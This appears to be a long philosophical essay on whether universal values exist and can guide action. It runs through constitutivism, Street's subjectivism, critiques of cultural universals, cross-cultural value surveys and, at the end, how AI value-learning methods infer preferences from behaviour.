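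In later work, Korsgaard argued that to act is to make oneself into a unified person, and that only someone who follows Kant's categorical imperative can do this properly. Her argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that standards for action come from what it is to be an agent. The rules of chess are similar, since someone who ignores how the pieces move isn't playing chess.

For the hermit, this approach is stricter than Gewirth's. Beyleveld notes that Kant's principle forbids people to damage their own capacity to act, except to prevent harm at least as great. If valuing anything commits the hermit to valuing his own humanity, he can't treat his life as disposable merely because he no longer cares about it.

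Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks us to imagine a "shmagent", who does things very much like actions but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be built into action. If someone tells him that he isn't really an agent, he can agree and ask why he should be one. The rules of chess give a person no reason to play chess rather than some similar game, and the standards of agency likewise seem to give the shmagent no reason to be an agent. They would then be formally normative, like the rules of etiquette, but perhaps not authoritative.

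Some constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency, because even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is something an agent does. This isn't convincing by itself. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess all day can't leave the game, but that alone gives him no reason to try to win.

A better reply is that the shmagent asks for something constitutivists don't have to provide. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a person with a headache has a reason to take a painkiller without first needing a reason to be the kind of creature that feels pain. This reply removes one objection, but constitutivists still have to show that the standards of agency are more like the headache than like the rules of chess. They also have to show that these standards include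 concern for other people, since a well-organised torturer seems to be as unified an agent as anyone else.

### Reasons that depend on what someone already values

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that values come from the point of view of someone who values things. But, as Walden explains, she denies that this point of view commits everyone to any substantive moral conclusions. In Street's view, what a person has reason to do depends on the values she happens to start with. In the more precise version given in a Harvard University seminar handout, a fact is a reason for someone to do something because her judgment that it is a reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of all her other normative judgments.

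People can still be wrong about their reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) discuss Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks Ann does have a reason to buy one, given what she cares about. The callous councillor could be making a similar mistake. If he cares about his reputation, or about a nephew who drinks from the well, he has a reason to close it whether he realises this or not.

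But if closing the well would serve nothing he cares about, he has no reason to close it. Street accepts this kind of result even in extreme cases. She thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torturing people above everything else and has conclusive reasons to do it. Other people would have excellent reasons to stop him, but he wouldn't be mistaken about his own. Many people will find this hard to believe, and they can ask a version of Moore's open question: even if Caligula's judgment that he has reason to torture people survives scrutiny by his other judgments, does he really have such a reason?

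On Street's view, survival is valuable for almost everyone because almost everyone's values support it. But if the hermit's indifference to survival is consistent with everything else he values, he hasn't overlooked a good, as Finnis would claim he has, and he violates no standard of agency by neglecting his survival. A survey of the villagers is also more useful on this view than in the original argument about the well, because sufficiently detailed answers would be evidence of what each villager has reason to do. The answers still wouldn't settle what the councillor has reason to do, because that depends on his own values.

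## Why universal values may say little and specific values may not be universal

If people's reasons depend on what they already value, as Street thinks, then a value that everyone held would give everyone a reason to act on it. Security seems a good candidate, since hardly anyone wants to be insecure, but people who want security may not all want the same thing.

Suppose a villager dies in a knife fight, and the council proposes that constables search every house for weapons. All the villagers want security, but they mean different things by it.

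| What a villager means by security | View of the searches |
|---|---|
| Freedom from violent death | For them, if they would prevent killings |
| Protection by kin | Against them, because they would disarm the brothers and cousins who protect her |
| Privacy from the state | Against them, because constables should stay out of people's homes |
| Public order | For them, unless they would cause a riot |

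The villagers' agreement that security matters doesn't settle whether to search the houses. "Constables must stay out of people's homes" would settle it, but the villagers don't all accept that. The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. A value that every culture shares must be stated in general terms, because cultures differ about the details.
2. A value guides action only through its details.
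3. Therefore, what every culture shares does not guide action, and what guides action is not something every culture shares.

A convenient name for this problem, though not an established one, is the universality-meaningfulness dilemma.

### Fake universals

The reasoning behind the first premise comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. His paper *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man* (1966) criticises the long search for a *consensus gentium*, a set of things that all peoples agree are right, real or attractive. Several twentieth-century anthropologists had revived the search by listing institutions, such as religion, marriage and property, that they thought existed everywhere.

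Geertz replied that such lists achieve universality by leaving out the content. Every people may have a religion if religion is "man's most fundamental orientation to reality", but that definition has to cover both Aztec priests, who cut out the hearts of living victims, and the Zuni, who danced for rain. He called such categories "fake universals", a phrase he borrowed from his fellow anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, and thought even shelter was one.

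Geertz's best example comes from Clyde Kluckhohn, who had noted that the Zuni prize restraint, while the Kwakiutl encourage people to show off. Kluckhohn suggested that both peoples were loyal to one universal value, prizing the norms of one's own culture. Geertz called this "sheer evasion", and he was right. A Zuni and a Kwakiutl who followed this supposed value would do opposite things, and it would not help a Zuni who wonders whether restraint is a good idea.

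Geertz wanted to know what defines human beings, not what they ought to do, so the dilemma extends his point. But his essay also offers some support for the second premise. He argued that people inherit only very general capacities and depend on their culture to learn how to use them. People have an innate capacity to speak, for example, but they can only speak a particular language, such as English, which they have to learn. Similarly, people may only be able to pursue security in some particular form.

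Both premises are too strong, however. Geertz claimed that calling religion universal logically conflicts with giving it much specific content, because a universal must have the same content everywhere. But two cultures can share part of a value without sharing all of it, and the shared part need not be empty. Whatever people mean by security, hardly anyone would call a village secure while a neighbour was secretly poisoning its well. A general value can therefore rule some things out. The more defensible version of the dilemma is that the more general a value is, the fewer disputes it can settle. To escape it, someone would have to find a value general enough for everyone to share that still settles questions like the one about the searches.

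### Capabilities

Martha Nussbaum states values generally and lets each society work out the details. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities, which are things people should be able to do or be. They include living a life of normal length, having good health, forming attachments to others and taking part in politics. She thinks every government should bring all its citizens up to a minimum level of each. People need not use their capabilities, so a monk who could eat but chooses to fast does not count against the list.

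Security comes mainly under bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from violent assault. Nussbaum expects legislatures and courts to specify such items in light of their country's history. Her usual example is free speech. Germany bans some antisemitic speech that the United States protects, and she thinks each policy may be right for its country. Likewise, villagers who remember a massacre might reasonably allow the searches, while villagers who remember a secret police force might reasonably forbid them.

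The difficulty is deciding which local versions are acceptable. Suppose a village holds that a woman is secure when she is under her husband's protection, and that he may hit her if she disobeys. Nussbaum's list excludes this version because its entry on bodily integrity explicitly mentions domestic violence. That seems right, but it means the list contains something the village rejects. If Nussbaum removed the mention of domestic violence, the village could claim to respect bodily integrity while husbands beat their wives.

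Nussbaum can accept this, because she bases the list on the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, not on what every culture already believes. She hopes that people from many traditions will come to endorse it. Her list can therefore guide action, but it begins with a normative claim, and its universality must be argued for.

### Signs in Prague

The political theorist Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with a news film of people marching in Prague in 1989. Some carried signs with only the word "Truth" or "Justice" on them. Walzer knew immediately what they meant and supported the marchers. He thought they wanted laws that applied equally to everyone and an end to arbitrary arrests and the privileges of the party elite. But he expected them to rely on values from their own history once they had won and had to design a health service.

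Walzer uses "thin" for the morality that outsiders could share with the marchers, and "thick" for the detailed morality of a particular society. By "thick" he means rich in local meaning, which is different from the sense in which "cruel" is a thick concept. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* quotes his description of the moral minimum as "some reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". On this view, societies start with complete moralities rather than adding details to a few universal values. These moralities turn out to have some things in common, such as objections to tyranny and brutality.

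Thin morality guides action, since people abroad could see they should support the marchers. It would also rule out the searches if the constables raided only the homes of the council's critics. But it doesn't settle whether constables may search every house under a judge's supervision, which is what the villagers are arguing about. The signs in Prague were easy to agree with partly because everyone could see who was holding them. The police could have carried a sign saying "Security", and the crowd might have wanted security too.

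The content of the minimum also depends on which societies count. Kelly (2018), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, reads Walzer's minimum as an overlap between conceptions of justice that each rest on a local consensus. If one of those societies approves of slavery, a ban on slavery is not part of the overlap. Walzer could exclude that society as unjust, but he would then be choosing societies by a moral standard that the overlap was supposed to provide.

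Critics also objected that if standards of justice are internal to a culture, nobody can criticise a culture radically. Walzer answers in *Maximalism and the Social Critic*, a chapter of the same book, that the most common kind of criticism comes from inside the culture. A woman whose brothers beat her can point out that they are supposed to protect her. This criticism relies on a thick value and may well be effective, but only where people already think brothers should protect their sisters.

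### Rights without reasons

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain thought people could agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In a speech to UNESCO in 1947, he gave the example of a Christian and a rationalist who both believe in human rights. Each thinks the other's justification is wrong, and Maritain was sure his own was the only sound one, but they can still draw up a list of rights together. Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, hoped for a worldwide agreement of this kind. He compared it to what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with incompatible views of the world support the same norms for their own reasons.

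The villagers already have a small agreement of this kind, since those who rely on their kin and those who want privacy both oppose the searches. But people who agree for different reasons may disagree about the next case. If the council leaves the houses alone and tells the constables to confiscate any knife carried in the street, the villagers who care about privacy at home may have no objection, while those who rely on armed cousins will object as strongly as before.

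Maritain's main evidence was the support for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. Some writers have also cited a survey that UNESCO carried out while the Declaration was being drafted. In 2005, a political theorist told the anthropologist Mark Goodale that this survey had proved all the world's cultures contained the principles of human rights. Goodale then searched the archives and concluded that the survey had not shown this, as he describes in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*.

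According to Goodale's article in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 copies of its survey and received about sixty replies from intellectuals and other prominent people. Some of the replies were hostile. The British critic Herbert Read wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist "on the universal scale". The commission responsible for the Declaration voted 8 to 4 against using UNESCO's report or even sending it to member states. The agreement reached in 1948 was between governments, at a time when much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule.

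Elinor Gardner, in *Nature and Rights*, doubts that the Declaration contains practical conclusions. A practical conclusion tells people to do or not do something specific, such as "No one shall perform medical experiments on unwilling subjects". The Declaration forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", which might or might not include tear gas, sleep deprivation or spanking a child. It also gives children a right to an education that promotes tolerance, and gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education, without explaining what should happen if the parents choose an intolerant one. Gardner agrees with MacIntyre that without a shared idea of the human good, agreement on the Declaration is only "a consensus of moral platitudes".

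The Declaration has the same problem with security. Article 3 gives everyone a right to "security of person", Article 12 forbids arbitrary interference with anyone's privacy or home, and Article 29 allows laws to limit rights for the sake of public order. A government could cite Articles 3 and 29 in favour of the searches, and its opponents could cite Article 12. Which side is right depends partly on whether the searches are "arbitrary", which is a normative question. Maritain anticipated this problem in *Man and the State* (1951). In a passage that Crisis Magazine's *Rights, Virtue and the Common Good* quotes, he says that people's hierarchy of values determines how they think rights should be put into practice.

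Gardner's objection is strongest against the broad articles. Her own example, a ban on medical experiments, is specific enough to tell a doctor what not to do, and a Christian, a communist and a liberal can all support it for different reasons. So Maritain's method can produce agreements that guide action, particularly when they forbid something narrow that people have recently seen done. Such agreements are valuable, but they don't provide a general standard of security, and people have to reach each one separately.

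### Shared problems

Perhaps people share the same problems, and their values are different answers to them. Geertz describes an early version of this view, which the sociologist Talcott Parsons, Kluckhohn and others proposed in the 1940s. They looked for "invariant points of reference" in human biology, psychology and social life, such as every society's need to produce new members and distribute goods. On this view, institutions like the family and trade are responses to these needs.

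Nussbaum defended a philosophical version in "Non-Relative Virtues" (1988). On her account, everyone has to deal with certain areas of life, such as danger, bodily appetite and the distribution of scarce goods, and a virtue is whatever it takes to deal with one of them well. Two societies with different ideas of courage are then giving rival answers to the same question of how to deal well with danger, which explains how they can disagree and how one might learn from the other.

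This view fits security well. Kin who take revenge, constables who patrol the streets and laws that restrain the constables could all be responses to the vulnerability that Hart described. The view also allows some criticism of these responses. If blood feuds kill more people than they protect, the families involved have a reason to try something else.

Geertz objected that the connection between needs and institutions is too loose. Almost any institution serves several needs, and nobody can say precisely which need explains which institution. He was criticising a way of explaining institutions, but the looseness is a bigger problem for anyone who wants guidance. Human vulnerability is compatible with all four ideas of security, so it gives us no reason to prefer one. Comparing them by the number of deaths would favour the villager who wants freedom from violent death, because it would judge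 the other ideas by hers.

People may also disagree about what the problem is. Someone who wants privacy from the state is worried about the constables, a problem that a society without constables doesn't have. Calling something a problem is also a value judgment, like calling a life flourishing, unless "problem" means only that people are vulnerable and dislike being hurt.

### From agreement to authority

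Even if one of these approaches succeeded completely and everyone in the world agreed on a detailed account of security, their agreement would still be a descriptive fact about what people think, like the survey of the villagers about their well. Traditional appeals to a *consensus gentium* supply the bridge principle that if everyone agrees that something is right, it is right.

This principle is hard to believe. If a disease killed everyone except one clan, which thought that security required killing its enemies' children, that view would become universal without becoming any more correct. The principle also implies that a rule could lose its authority just because one person changed her mind.

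A more plausible suggestion is that agreement is evidence. If ten people measure a field separately and get the same result, the result is probably correct, although their agreement doesn't make the field that size. Gardner explains that Maritain treated agreement on human rights this way, as a sign of a natural law that people know by inclination, even if they reject the philosophy behind it. This would explain why Christians, communists and secular humanists all reacted with horror to the Nazi camps.

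Agreement about values is good evidence that they are right only if people are fairly reliable judges and reached their views independently. Ten people who use the same faulty tape measure will agree on the wrong length. Natural selection might likewise have given people the same beliefs about survival and security whether or not those beliefs are true, and conquest, trade and missionaries have spread other values around the world. Even without a common cause, the claim that people are reliable judges of what is right is itself a bridge principle, a premise that links descriptive facts to normative claims.

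Agreement may also make a rule legitimate, roughly meaning that a government is entitled to enforce it. Rawls was concerned with legitimacy. Tim Connolly explains that Rawls thought a free society will always contain conflicting views about the meaning of life, and that only force could make everyone live by one of them. An overlapping consensus lets people live under common rules they have freely accepted. If the villagers had all freely agreed to the searches, a villager who later shut her door on the constables would have a weaker complaint than if the council had imposed the searches on her, though the policy might still be foolish.

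A value that appears in every culture doesn't have the legitimacy of an agreement, because people who happen to hold the same view have not agreed to anything. Two villages on opposite sides of a mountain may both require every household to keep a guard dog, but neither has given the other permission to enforce the rule. Even a real agreement may not bind people who had no say in it, such as children or the subjects of a colonial government, and a threat can invalidate it. Its authority also depends on the principle that people may be held to what they freely accept. That principle is plausible, but it is normative, and universal acceptance would not be enough to establish it.

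## What cross-cultural studies find about shared values

Universal agreement on a value wouldn't make it right, but it matters whether people agree and in how much detail. Several large studies bear on the universality-meaningfulness dilemma, though most can detect agreement only at a general level.

### Schwartz's circle

The dominant theory in this field comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as goals that guide people's lives across many situations and that matter more to some people than to others. In 1992 he identified ten values and arranged them in a circle. One action can serve two neighbouring values, as skydiving might serve both stimulation (excitement and novelty) and hedonism (pleasure). Values on opposite sides conflict, as stimulation does with security (the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and oneself). Schwartz groups security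 with conformity and tradition as conservation values.

The theory predicts that people who care a lot about security will care relatively little about excitement. This could be true in every country even if people in some countries cared far more about security than people in others.

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rated 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with little schooling found this hard, so he replaced the abstract values with short portraits. Each portrait describes what is important to a person, such as being wealthy, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Because the format is simple, researchers have also tried it on language models.

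A villager who relies on her armed brothers and one who relies on constables could both give a 6 to a portrait of someone who wants to be safe. Their answers would show that both care about security, but not that they disagree about the house searches. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divides the circle into 19 narrower values. It splits security into personal security (safety in one's immediate surroundings) and societal security (safety and stability in the wider society). This distinction might help identify the villager who wants public order, but it would not show whether a villager relies on her brothers or on constables.

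Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report the largest test of the refined theory in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. They analysed answers from 53,472 people on every inhabited continent, in 32 languages, using three portraits for each value. Their statistical method places two values close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. When they pooled all the groups, the 19 values fell into exactly the predicted order around the circle.

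The match was weaker in individual groups. All 49 groups closely resembled the pooled result on the dimension of the circle that separates personal from social values. On the other dimension, which separates growth from self-protection (including security), 40 groups matched closely, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. More developed societies tended to match better (the correlation with the Human Development Index was 0.48). The choice of questionnaire also affects how universal the circle looks. In an earlier study, in which 53 samples of teachers answered Schwartz's original questionnaire, the average match was only 0.53, on a measure where researchers usually require at least 0.85 or 0.9.

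The studies also found that the values had a similar order of importance in most places. Kindness to people close to oneself, independence and concern for others came near the top, and tradition and power near the bottom, as they had in an earlier study of 62 countries. Societal and personal security ranked seventh and eighth of the 19 values. The averages for personal security varied least between groups, and those for tradition varied most.

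These results are weak evidence that people everywhere care about their own safety to about the same extent. Answers to the three portraits of personal security were acceptably consistent with one another in only 16 of the 49 groups, so their average may not measure a single thing. Most of the samples were also made up of people the local researchers could easily recruit, and the average age was 19 in the Costa Rican sample and 46 in the South African one.

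### When equal scores mean different things

Suppose that people in three invented countries rate how much they resemble someone who wants to be safe. Researchers usually model such answers with a simple equation, which *Education and Attitudes Toward Migration in a Cross Country Perspective* applies to European survey data:

answer = intercept + loading × level + error

The level is how much a person really cares about security. The loading is how much the answer rises when the level rises by one point. The intercept is the predicted answer for someone whose level is zero. Random errors roughly cancel out when researchers average many people's answers.

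| Country | Intercept | Loading | Average level | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 + (1 × 3) = 4 |
| Southland | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 + (1 × 2) = 4 |
| Eastland | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 + (1.5 × 2) = 4 |

The average answer is 4 in all three countries, but people in Northland care more about security than people in the other two. In Southland, it may be polite to say you are somewhat like a cautious person, which would raise everyone's answer by a point. In Eastland, the translation may turn small differences in concern into large differences in answers.

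A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works in the same way in every country. There are three levels, and each adds a condition:

- Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same values in every country.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how strongly security is related to other things, such as support for the police.
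- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers safely compare average levels of concern for security.

In the example, Northland and Southland meet the metric condition but not the scalar one.

Researchers can't directly observe how much someone cares about a value, so they compare several items meant to measure it. If one security portrait gets much higher answers in Southland than they would expect from the other security portraits, its intercept is probably different there. But if politeness raised the answers to all the security portraits equally, the result would look like a real difference in concern. So even a questionnaire that passes the scalar test might give a misleading comparison.

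Eldad Davidov and colleagues tested the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire that the European Social Survey uses. They could distinguish only seven of the ten values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. These seven showed metric but not scalar invariance. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues concluded in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) that comparing countries' averages might therefore not be meaningful.

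The refined questionnaire has the same limitation. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it with an index of fit, on which 1 is perfect, and allowed a drop of at most 0.01 for each added condition. For the conservation values, which include both kinds of security, the index fell only from 0.940 to 0.933 when they required equal loadings. It fell to 0.865 when they also required equal intercepts, which is the scalar test, and none of the four groups of values passed that test. An earlier version did better in eight Westernised countries, where ten of the 19 values had at least partial scalar invariance across most of them. Schwartz and Cieciuch expect that researchers may get better results if they compare fewer countries or use approximate tests, which allow small differences between countries.

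These findings rule out claims such as that Vietnamese people care more about security than Swedes. Schwartz and Cieciuch think metric invariance is still enough to compare how different groups rank their values. This seems too generous, because if people in one country find it embarrassing to resemble someone who wants power, power will rank lower in their answers than in their actual values. The similar rankings are therefore suggestive evidence of shared values, but they could partly reflect similar ideas about what is respectable to say.

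Schwartz and Cieciuch also take metric invariance to suggest that values have virtually the same meaning in all 49 groups, which is true only in a limited sense. If safety means armed brothers in one village and constables in another, people in both who want safe surroundings may still be equally likely to want a stable society. The factor loadings that metric invariance compares could then be identical, even though the villages would vote differently on the searches. Metric invariance is evidence that groups share a general value, but it doesn't show what that value means in each place.

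### Cooperation in 60 societies

Anthropologists who live in a society for a year or more learn things that a questionnaire can't capture. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used their reports to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of cooperative behaviour morally good.

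The study covered 60 societies that an earlier project had chosen to represent the world's regions. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. Coders checked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 instances, and the behaviour was presented as good in 961 of them.

| Behaviour | Societies with a positive mention | Examples from the coding instructions |
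|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | Not stealing, at least from one's own group |
| Helping family | 47 | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | 44 | Working together, going to war to defend the group |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Returning a favour, taking revenge, forgiving those who apologise |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | Obeying people of higher rank |
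| Being brave | 32 | Showing courage in battle, enduring pain |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 | Sharing spoils equally or according to effort |

The one negative judgment concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one report, they admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid, but according to seven other paragraphs, they approved of respecting property.

A positive mention shows that at least one source presented the behaviour as good in that society, but not how many people there agreed or how strongly. The instructions also counted any paragraph that used the words "property rights" as a positive mention, even though an anthropologist might use those words only to explain who farmed which field. The absence of a mention is weak evidence that people didn't value something. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have positive mentions of more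 of the seven values (a correlation of 0.43), so some of the gaps probably reflect what anthropologists happened to write down.

The coding was least reliable for fairness. Two of the researchers coded every paragraph, and a third coder who didn't know the hypothesis checked the paragraphs those two thought relevant. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for fairness, mainly because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing as fairness. The coders settled their differences by discussion.

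Even so, if many societies had condemned helping relatives or returning favours, the study would probably have found some, so it is good evidence against the view that moral codes have nothing in common. But the shared values are very general, and the table shows how much local variation each one covers. A village that demanded revenge for every killing and a village that accepted apologies could both count as valuing reciprocity. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed slavery. A rule against stealing and a rule against helping slaves escape might both count as respect for property.

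Fairness raises the same difficulty. In a comment published with the paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared reward. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the other thought an equal split was fairer. The coding instructions count both divisions as fair. In another comment, the philosopher David Wong suggested that the concept of cooperation may be too broad to show which form of it suits a given situation.

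Curry and colleagues also could not measure how societies ranked the seven values. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that some societies insisted on revenge where others put group solidarity first. The villagers have this kind of dispute, since some would rather trust their kin than the village's constables. Finding that family and group loyalty are both good everywhere would not help them decide between the two.

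Security is not one of the seven values, although several of them affect it. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that hitting someone without permission seems to be a basic moral offence everywhere. Curry and colleagues replied that the morality of harm depends on its context. On their theory, people will condemn assault, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some harm between competing groups as neither good nor bad. If this is right, a woman whose village regards her husband's blows as punishment would be protected by a particular view about who may punish whom, but not by a general norm about violence.

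In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to 256 societies by replacing the human coders with software that searched the reports for words associated with each of the seven values. They checked the software against the earlier coding and again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. The larger sample makes it less likely that the 60 societies were unusual, but the study used the same archive and the same seven categories, so it has many of the same weaknesses. Counting words is also a poor way to learn what a value requires in a particular society, because an anthropologist may use "loyalty" for very different obligations.

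### Flourishing in 22 countries

The Global Flourishing Study measures how people say their lives are going, not what they value. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report its first main results in *The Global Flourishing Study*, using nationally representative samples totalling 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories. The study defines flourishing as the extent to which every part of someone's life is good, including their community and surroundings. This definition is openly evaluative, so the study doesn't try to describe flourishing without normative terms.

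Its main index averages answers to twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 10. Two questions cover each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial stability. For example, respondents rate their physical health, how far they agree that they understand their purpose in life, and how often they worry about safety, food or housing.

Indonesia had the highest average flourishing score, 8.10, and Japan had the lowest, 5.89. Some patterns recurred in nearly every country. People with jobs reported higher flourishing than unemployed people, and adults who reported abuse in childhood had lower scores than those who didn't. But the size of these differences varied: the gap between employed and unemployed people was 1.50 points in the United States and only 0.09 in Kenya, where it may have been due to chance. Married people usually scored higher than single people,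 but lower in India and Tanzania. Scores tended to rise with age overall, but to fall in Poland and Tanzania.

The findings about jobs and abuse suggest that some conditions affect people's lives in similar ways across cultures, though these findings are associations and don't establish causes. They also concern only a general idea of flourishing. A nun and a merchant might both strongly agree that they understand their purpose in life, but we couldn't infer from their equal scores whether they would admire each other's lives.

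Researchers disagree about how well one measure can fit so many countries. Critics have long complained that research on well-being relies on Western ideas and samples. The study's *Cohort update* (2026) presents its wide range of countries as a response to this criticism. The index also has some support from its internal consistency, since people within each country who answered one question positively tended to answer the others positively too (reliability coefficients were between 0.77 and 0.96). Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele had earlier tested a version of the index on 8,873 people in five countries (*Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, 2019).

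However, neither including more countries nor finding internally consistent answers makes the answers comparable across countries. The answers in Northland and Southland could be equally consistent even though their intercepts differ. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people may interpret both the questions and the 0-to-10 scale differently, and they ask readers not to treat the ordered averages as rankings. But they do not think differences in interpretation explain all the differences in scores. Japan also scored low on questions with only two possible answers, so a habit of choosing the middle of the scale can't fully explain its low scores.

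The relations between the questions may also vary. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* cites growing evidence that flourishing depends on people's social and cultural setting, and notes that national income per person in the 22 countries ranges from $1,326 in Tanzania to $80,412 in the United States. Worry about monthly expenses could mean fear of hunger in one country and fear of missing a mortgage payment in another. If so, a single total would treat different problems as the same.

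The choice of questions also affects the results. Mexico has the second-highest average without the two financial questions, but falls to fourth, behind Israel and the Philippines, when they are included. Whether money is part of a good life or only a means to it is a philosophical question. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on it and publish both versions.

They explain that the main index leaves out the community because they expected people to agree more about what is good for an individual than about the right type of community or government. They also left out spiritual well-being because they found it hard to define in a way that the world's religions would accept. These are sensible decisions for an international survey. But the villagers' argument about the searches is largely about what kind of community they should have, a subject the index omits because people disagree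 about it.

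## What a machine can learn about values from human behaviour

Engineers who want AI systems to act on human values, a goal known as value alignment, rely more on what people choose than on what they say they value in surveys. One of their methods, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function that would explain a person's recorded behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a score. If a driver always slows down near schools, the inferred function might include a large penalty for hitting children. With this function, a machine can try to do better than the driver or cope with roads the driver never saw, which it couldn't do by only copying the driver.

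Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores r₁ and r₂ to the raters' choices:

probability of choosing answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

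If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If answer 1 scores one point more, it is 73%.

Both methods use choices as evidence of what people want. Suppose the council buys a machine to fetch the villagers' water. Before anyone has tested the well for arsenic, the machine records a villager drawing water there every day, although the spring is just as close.

### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what such a machine could infer if it didn't know how rational the villager was. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The machine sees only the behaviour. At least three combinations would produce it:

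| Agent | Reward for using the well | Reward for using the spring | How the agent chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Well |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Well |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Uses the well whatever the rewards | Well |

Watching for longer doesn't help, because all three agents will go to the well tomorrow too. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. They prove that any behaviour is still compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore never rules out any reward function.

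Someone who knew about the arsenic would suggest a fourth explanation, that the villager wants to live and wrongly believes the well is clean. If that is right, the machine should bring him spring water. If it models him as rational and informed, it will bring him the poisoned well water. If it models him as anti-rational, it will bring spring water for an absurd reason, and if it models him as having no preferences, it may bring either.

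Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem in 2017 that shows how much the villager could lose because of this ignorance. Suppose one kind of water is worth 1 point to him and the other −1, but the machine can't tell which is which. If it picks one, he may lose 2 points compared with getting the better water. If it tosses a coin, he will lose 1 point on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

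Telling the machine to prefer simple explanations would not rule out the anti-rational one, however contrived it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to the program for the rational villager, one for the reward function and one for the planner, gives a program for the anti-rational one. The two programs are almost equally long, so the machine can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

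Simplicity also favours some unhelpful explanations. Any complete explanation of the villager's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. Adding that he acts this way regardless of reward, or that he wants to do exactly what he does, takes only a few more lines of code. A realistic explanation would also have to describe his biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

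Milder ambiguities remain even when the machine knows how people plan. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that all produce the same behaviour. For example, a reward function could subtract reward when the villager enters the market square and add it back at the next step. The two changes cancel out, so he behaves the same way as he would without them. Confusing these reward functions does no harm while his surroundings stay the same, whereas mistaking a reward function for its opposite could kill him.

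### Whether this is Hume's problem

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem, with the villager's behaviour as the "is" and his reward function as the "ought". This is misleading, because the villager's desire to live is a descriptive fact about him. The machine can't infer that desire from his behaviour, just as a doctor may be unable to tell which of two illnesses is causing a cough.

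Even if the machine could read minds, it would still need a bridge principle to get from "he wants to live" to "I ought to keep him alive". A poisoner wants his victim to die, and knowing this wouldn't give the machine a reason to help him.

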